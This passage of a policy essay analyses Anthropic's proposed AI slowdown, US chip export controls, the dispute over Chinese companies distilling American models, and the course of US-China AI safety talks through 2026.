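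His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic has committed to this on its own.
- Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments where the law stands in the way.
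- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that each side is complying.

*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) explains Amodei's argument that democracies can slow down only by the size of their lead over Chinese projects. Suppose American companies are eight months ahead and halve their speed while Chinese companies keep their pace. The lead shrinks by half a month every month and is gone after 16 months. By then, the slowdown has delayed dangerous capabilities by eight months. To gain the "extra year or two" that Amodei wants for safety research, the Americans would need to start with a lead of 12 to 24 months.

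Anthropic thinks the United States could secure a lead of this size if it stopped chip smuggling, the renting of foreign data centres and unauthorised copying of American models. Amodei can therefore ask for a slowdown and for chip controls in the same essay, because the controls would help secure the lead that a slowdown would use up. The calculation may be too pessimistic, however. If Chinese companies depend on copying American models, they will also slow down when those models improve more slowly, and the lead will last longer.

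Amodei also agrees with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". He expects that Chinese developers would take risks that American companies avoid, and that China could use AI-driven drones to dominate democracies militarily. Anthropic adds that AI could replace the police and censors that an authoritarian government depends on.

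A lead can protect people. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview, a model that could find and combine software flaws on its own. With its help, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure. But anyone can install the repaired browser, so Chinese users benefited too.

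Supporters also expect a lead to help in negotiations. Anthropic thinks productive talks with China are most likely when the United States has a large lead in capabilities. The company has a commercial interest in this view, since the controls also weaken its Chinese competitors. But it has some reason to worry that they are not cautious enough. By its count, only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. A large American lead would delay dangerous Chinese models, though the same figure could also be a reason to share safety methods with those laboratories.

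Others think Amodei concedes too much. Trump has repeatedly said that the nation that leads in AI "wins", and Leavy (2026) sides with him against a slowdown in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

### What a lead could cost

China's Foreign Ministry responded to Amodei's essay by warning that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Amodei had written that a worldwide slowdown would require cooperation with China, but Chinese readers also saw a plan to keep their country behind. In the same week, Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, supported a dialogue on AI. Chinese anger at the controls therefore does not rule out interest in talks.

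The Cairo Review argues that American policy has blocked progress on an international safety regime, because nobody can establish globally acceptable guardrails without China's government and companies. Secrecy makes this worse, because as American developers work more closely with their government, other countries, including allies, find it harder to tell how close the leaders are to AGI. The essay quotes Amodei's own 2017 warning that a race with China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes".

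The Cairo Review sees war as the greater danger. If Beijing believed that American companies were close to AGI, it might attack their data centres or move against Taiwan, where TSMC makes their chips. Bauschard likewise suspects that China would see an overwhelming American lead as leaving it little time to act. This is a particular problem for Anthropic's plan, because a two-year lead would allow a longer slowdown than an eight-month lead but would also give China more reason to fear what the United States might do with it.

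The two sides disagree about whether Chinese AI serves the military. According to the Cairo Review, the leading Chinese developers are civilian companies with little or no connection to the military, so the official reason for the chip controls is largely mistaken. Anthropic replies that the Chinese military already uses DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. These claims are partly compatible, because an army can download a civilian company's open-weight model without the company's involvement. Chip controls cannot take back a downloaded model, but they can limit how many copies the army runs and how good the next version is.

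The Cairo Review doubts that any company with military ties would send sensitive data to rented chips in a foreign data centre, since no government would allow it. If so, the November rule mainly restricts commercial developers. That may still slow the development of models that China's army later downloads, but it also supports China's complaint that the United States wants to hold back the whole industry.

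The harm the controls do also depends on how near superintelligence is. A short delay matters a great deal if AI is about to transform military power, but much less if progress levels off, and the loss of markets and goodwill may then outweigh its benefit. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* discusses this view in connection with looser controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called the looser policy "nuts". SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in January that Amodei expected the critical period within the next several years and saw no reason to give China's AI industry "a giant boost" during it.

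A government can bargain with chip controls only if it is willing to relax them. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He proposes that the United States use the threat of slowing China's progress to get an agreement that binds both countries. Amodei wants to keep the controls, so his plan gives China less reason to agree.

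Protecting the lead can also strain relations with third countries. In August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Pax Silica* on a draft American letter warning 35 partner countries that they could not also join China's AI framework. If those countries complied, fewer governments would belong to both groups, and American and Chinese officials would have fewer places to meet through an intermediary they both trusted.

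### The distillation dispute

A company can lose part of its lead even if it keeps all its chips and files. Suppose a developer wants its model to write better software. It sends 100,000 programming problems to a stronger model, asks for the reasoning as well as the answers, and runs the programs. If 80,000 of them work, it trains its own model to reproduce those solutions step by step. The developer never sees the stronger model's weights, and its own model will be worse at many other things, but it gets thousands of good examples without running the experiments that made them possible.

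Companies often distil their own large models to make cheaper ones, but the dispute is about distilling a competitor's model against its terms of use. On September 8, 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. According to their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026), Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and Z.ai extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly reached the models through grey-market resellers known as "transfer stations" and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers.

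The agencies allege, for instance, that Moonshot used a significant amount of output from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. They also say DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the copied data.

The agencies' broadest claim, that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' work, is an inference from the scale and sophistication of the copying. Large models train on trillions of tokens, so a few billion would be a small part of the total, although good examples count for more in the last stages of training. At least one part of the account is also confusing, because it lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Neither source model came out until later that year, and R1 had appeared in January. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models,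 or made a mistake.

ABC News reports that China accused the United States of suppressing Chinese companies to build a "monopoly of the AI industry". This disputes the motive behind the American charge of copying, but does not settle whether the copying took place.

Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict the use of their models in China. The restrictions have commercial and security purposes, but they are hard to enforce if the agencies are right about the resellers. In July Anthropic cited unauthorised distillation as a reason for tighter export controls (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). A company cannot hide its model's answers from the customers who buy them, so it has to choose its customers and monitor what they ask.

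Measures against copying can get in the way of safety testing. The agencies advise developers to look for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and to subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers. A researcher in Shanghai who opens an account through another country and sends 20,000 questions about dangerous chemistry would look much like a copier. If the company quietly made its answers worse, the researcher might conclude that the model was harmless. Developers could avoid this by registering trusted testers, but a Chinese tester would then need approval from a company that bars Chinese users.

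The dispute has brought American competitors closer together, since the agencies want them to share signs of copying with each other, the government and allies. It may also lead to more open American models. Bessent said in September that the United States needed to develop more of them to counter China's. Chinese researchers could download and test such models without permission, so competition for users might restore some of the access the fight over copying has removed.

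### Agreement in the middle of a dispute

The controls and the talks have often advanced at the same time.

| Date | Controls and accusations | Talks on AI |
|---|---|---|
| October and November 2023 | The United States widens its chip controls | Biden and Xi agree to hold talks |
| May 2024 | Chinese officials object to American restrictions | The Geneva meeting ends without a joint statement |
| January 2026 | The United States opens the way for H200 sales | None announced |
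| May 2026 | BIS reminds exporters that Chinese companies abroad need licences | Trump and Xi agree to hold talks |
| September 2026 | US agencies accuse six Chinese companies of copying | Trump and Xi approve the incident channel |
| November 2026 | The rule on remote access takes effect | Trump and Xi meet, with no new AI dialogue announced |

This record is evidence against the critics' strongest claim, that the controls prevent any progress on shared safety. China agreed to the channel less than a month after American agencies accused its best-known AI companies of theft. The pessimism of the Cairo Review essay was easier to defend when it was published in 2025.

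The record does not support the claim that productive talks need a large lead, either. China agreed to the channel when the best Chinese models were only months behind. The United States had also eased some of its chip controls earlier in the year, so the agreement is not evidence that pressure led Beijing to negotiate. Relations were also unusually warm for other reasons, including trade.

Neither government's account of the AI dialogue lists chip controls as a subject. At the earlier meeting in Geneva, the Chinese delegation raised American restrictions, and the meeting produced nothing. Leaving the subject out may have made an agreement possible in 2026, although two meetings under different presidents are too few to tell. It also means the United States did not openly trade chips for safety commitments, so the controls' value in bargaining remains untested.

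Either side can use the channel to warn the other about an accident without giving up any capability. The Center for American Progress wanted the September talks to begin discussing how to moderate the speed of AI development. IFP, which also wants to preserve American leadership in AI, proposed that the dialogue produce guidelines for AI that speeds up AI research and prepare ways to check compliance. China would have to concede more under either proposal, and might then insist on discussing the chips.

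The US Treasury is now involved in both policies. Bessent leads the American side of the talks, and his department wrote the November rule with the National Security Council (BIS, 2026). This could make a bargain easier, because the person negotiating with Vice-Premier He Lifeng has a say over the controls. But if a company that loses its data centres in February is also the source of the first serious incident, Vice-Premier He would have to decide whether to warn the official whose department helped cut it off.
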